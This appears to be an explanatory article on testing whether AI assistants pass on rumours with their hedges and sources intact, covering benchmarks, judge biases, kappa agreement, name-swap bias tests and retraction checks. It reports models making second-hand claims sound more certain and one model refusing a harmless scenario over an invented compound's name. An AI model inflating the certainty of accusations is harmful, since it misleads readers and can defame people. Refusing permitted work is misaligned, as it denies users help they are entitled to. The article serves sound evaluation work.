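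Tests of whether an answer's sources support it are useful for catching unsupported statements, but an answer can do well on them and still present a rumour as fact. Suppose Anna hears from Sam that Marek pads his invoices, then types "Marek pads his invoices" without mentioning Sam. The assistant tells Jo "Marek pads his invoices" and links to Anna's message. The answer gets full marks because the link works and the message contains the claim, but Jo doesn't learn that Anna was repeating a rumour.

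Priya's message should be easier to judge, because it includes the words "Sam heard". A strict test of support would reject the flat statement that a client dropped Marek. However, *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic judges often miss this kind of difference. The paper tests them with ForceBench, a benchmark of 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but the passage supports only one of them, and the other is slightly too strong. In one example, the passage says that a person with Ebola typically infects 1.5 to 2 others, and the stronger claim gives the figure as 2. A judge fails a pair if it doesn't score the supported claim higher.

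When four models judged whether the passage supported each claim, they failed on 47.2% of the pairs. When asked whether the passage justified a claim of that strength, they failed on 24.5%. Ties count as failures and the judges had only a few labels to choose from, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the judge preferred the stronger claim. The pairs were also deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often judges fail on ordinary answers. In practice, it is better to ask the judge about strength explicitly. A prompt that did so without listing the types of overstatement worked as well as one that listed them.

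ForceBench examines one passage at a time and doesn't consider the source's authority or whether several sources agree, so Anna's message would still pass. LaunderBench addresses that gap by tracing several pages to a shared origin, but it doesn't measure whether an answer blames the wrong person. A firm can borrow from both, but it still has to write its own test claims about people.

The length of the cited text also affects how easily a reader can check a claim. Among the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 43% cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs and 12% cited sentences. If Priya mentioned Marek in a long message about office furniture, a citation to the whole message would be correct, but Jo would have to search it for the words "Sam heard".

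### How scoring goes wrong

#### Counting words

The easiest way to score hedging is to count hedge words. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test of overconfidence on controversial topics that treats an answer as unhedged if it contains no hedging markers. With relayed claims, this method can misclassify both hedged and unhedged answers. "Priya was repeating a story from Sam" may be scored as unhedged because it contains no word on the list, although Jo can tell from it that the claim is second-hand. The word "possibly" can make "Marek padded his invoices, possibly in May" count as hedged, even though it applies only to the date.

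A longer list helps mainly with the phrases it was extended to catch, and still misses many other ways to express doubt. Kwon added forty terms to FACTWASH's list to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions, and the share it caught rose from 25% to 92%. On a second set, written afterwards, the extended list caught 14%. Three more rounds of additions raised that to 29%.

A model can recognise more hedges and attributions than a word list can. In another of Kwon's tests, a model read one sentence at a time and had to quote the words that showed a hedge or an attribution. It found 79% of the hedges and 60% of the attributions, while the word list found 62% and 45%, with about the same share of false alarms. But a model did worse than FACTWASH's automatic checks on 44 real memory entries, 20 of them bad. The checks caught 95% of the bad entries and Claude Sonnet 5 caught half, though the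 checks also raised more false alarms. On deliberately unusual phrases, a smaller Claude model beat the checks, 92% to 58%. A tester can run both methods and read the cases where they disagree.

Text similarity is a poor test of whether a system relays claims faithfully. Many search systems convert sentences into lists of numbers and compare them, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In *Manufactured Confidence*, a sentence saying Alice was "reportedly" an admin scored 0.92 against the plain claim, while a confident paraphrase of the claim scored 0.90. A test based on these scores would treat the hedged and unhedged versions as equivalent.

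#### Judges that share the system's habits

If the same model writes the answers and judges them, it may overlook its own mistakes. Kwon's labelled-field experiments had this weakness, so he rescored 1,941 stored memories with one fixed judge. The two sets of scores agreed 98% of the time, but both judges were Claude models and could have missed the same mistakes. A judge from another developer would be a better check.

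A judge can also be more accurate for some systems than for others. Jiao and colleagues' usual judge counted 53 upgrades by Qwen3-30B in 100 scenarios, while two stronger judges counted between 64 and 67. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the same check, the counts differed by at most one. A firm that compares two systems should therefore check the judge's work on both.

#### Lost replies

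The software that converts the judge's reply into a score may fail on the clearest cases. Kwon's software sometimes counted a memory as having lost its hedge because the judge had found two hedges and listed both. This error affected 6% of the trials run by then. He now stores every raw reply and reports how many needed a backup method to read (33 of 4,104).

A test also needs a rule for handling refusals. In one LaunderBench scenario, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to answer because the name of an invented compound matched that of a real explosive. Counting this refusal as caution would have made the model look better than it was. Jiao and colleagues excluded the scenario and reported the exclusion.

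#### Too few claims, or too much alike

Kwon drew the wrong conclusion about the value of labelled fields from ten claims about office projects, and corrected it after testing sixty claims from seven subject areas. Running the same ten claims more often wouldn't have solved the problem. If a tester runs 100 pairs three times, each version has 300 results but there are still only 100 different pairs, and an odd phrase in one pair can affect all three of its runs. Kwon therefore calculates uncertainty by resampling whole claims instead of individual runs. It also helps to have several people write the claims, since one author may always signal a rumour in the same way.

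### Checking the scores against human judgement

People should label a sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them or how the judge scored them. The simplest comparison is how often a person and the judge agree, but this can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. If each of them picked 10 of 100 answers at random to mark as "stated as fact", they would still agree on about 82 of the 100.

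Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then dividing by the largest possible difference. If the person and the judge agree on 90 of 100 answers, and chance alone would produce 82 agreements, kappa is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

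Kwon labelled 50 stored memories himself and agreed with the model judge on 43, for a kappa of 0.75. Six of the seven disagreements were among the 24 memories from bracketed asides, and one was among the 26 from labelled records. Uneven errors can create or hide a difference between two formats, so a tester should measure agreement separately for each system and for each half of the pairs. The sample was also too small to rule out a scoring error as large as the effect Kwon was measuring.

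People agree much more readily on some questions than on others. Jiao and colleagues' human annotators matched the judge on whether an answer stated the claim as fact. But when the five annotators had to choose among five labels, such as "hedged" and "traces source problem", their agreement with one another was only 0.64 on a multi-rater version of kappa.

For *From 'May' to 'Is'*, 129 people compared pairs of texts and judged which expressed more certainty. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a similar scale. The average of many answers can still be informative when individuals differ, and the study's model judge matched the average view better than a typical participant did. But a firm with only two or three raters should base its main result on whether the answer states the claim as fact, and use ratings of finer degrees of hedging as supporting evidence.

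The choice of raters can also affect the result. *Where did you get that?* (Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports that cybersecurity experts judged a summary to be fully supported by its source more often than general analysts did. If managers will read the assistant's answers, managers should label some of them.

### Testing for unequal treatment

An assistant might hedge a rumour about one person and state the same rumour about another as fact, which an average upgrading rate would hide. To check, the tester can take each rumour about Marek and change only his name, using names associated with different sexes or ethnic groups. Other versions can mention his nationality or describe him as the owner of a large, well-known company. The assistant should hedge every version equally because the evidence is the same.

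No study described here has tested whether models relay accusations faithfully. In the closest study, *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models credit people for their own words. They gave 11 models thousands of real quotations and asked for a brief summary of the context in which each was written, without asking who wrote it. The models left out any author's name least often for quotations by white men. The omission rate averaged about 10 percentage points higher for white women and Black men, and 15 points higher for Black women.

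Models are better at identifying famous authors, so a difference in fame could have looked like a difference in treatment. To prevent this, Berman and colleagues matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. When they repeated the test with the correct author's name in the prompt, the gaps were much smaller. GPT-5.1 then failed to credit 3.6% of the quotations by white men and 3.9% of those by Black women, a difference that could be due to chance. Some other models still showed clear gaps.

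The study is about credit for quotations, so it doesn't show that models accuse some groups more confidently. It does suggest a further test, in which the tester changes the source's name as well as the subject's. If an assistant names Sam as the source of a story but says only "a colleague" when the source is Anna, Jo can question only Sam.

An invented claim allows a cleaner comparison than a real quotation because the tester can change only the name. Each group needs several names, since a single name may also suggest an age or social class. The tester should replace the names with a neutral label before scoring, because a biased judge could score the groups differently even if the system treated them the same.

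A tester needs many claims to tell whether a small difference comes from bias or chance. Suppose a system makes 5 of 100 rumours sound more certain under one set of names, and 10, including the same 5, under another. Even if the names had no effect, five rumours treated differently would all differ in the same direction one time in 16. The tester should repeat the comparison with new claims before concluding that the system is biased or fair.

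### Long chains and later corrections

A test with a single rewrite may miss errors that build up. *From 'May' to 'Is'* had models paraphrase their own output up to five times and compared each version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one rewrite, and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The tester therefore has to try different numbers of rewrites and compare the final answer with Priya's original message, because each version might differ only slightly from the one before it.

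The answer should change when more people relay a claim, but not when more software does. If Sam's story passes through two more colleagues before Priya hears it, the assistant should report that it is even further from the source. If Priya's message passes through two more agents, Jo should still get the same account of who said what.

The study's researchers scored how two texts differed in certainty by showing them to a judge as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which was the original. The judge compared them twice, in opposite orders. If it picked a different text each time, the researchers counted a tie. A tester can use the same method to compare the answers about differently named contractors.

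ForceBench and LaunderBench don't test what happens when a source later withdraws a claim, so a firm has to add that test itself. After the assistant has told Jo the rumour, Sam writes that he confused Marek with somebody else. The tester asks Jo's question again the next day, and again after several unrelated updates to the memory. In a matched control, Sam instead corrects the date of a meeting, or withdraws a story about the other Marek. The score is the share of withdrawn claims that the assistant stops presenting as current suspicions, minus the share of claims that still stand but that it wrongly treats as withdrawn. Without the control, an assistant that forgot every rumour after a week would score highly.

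The tester should also check that the correction reaches everyone who heard the rumour and nobody else, and that the assistant still recognises the story as withdrawn when Anna repeats it.
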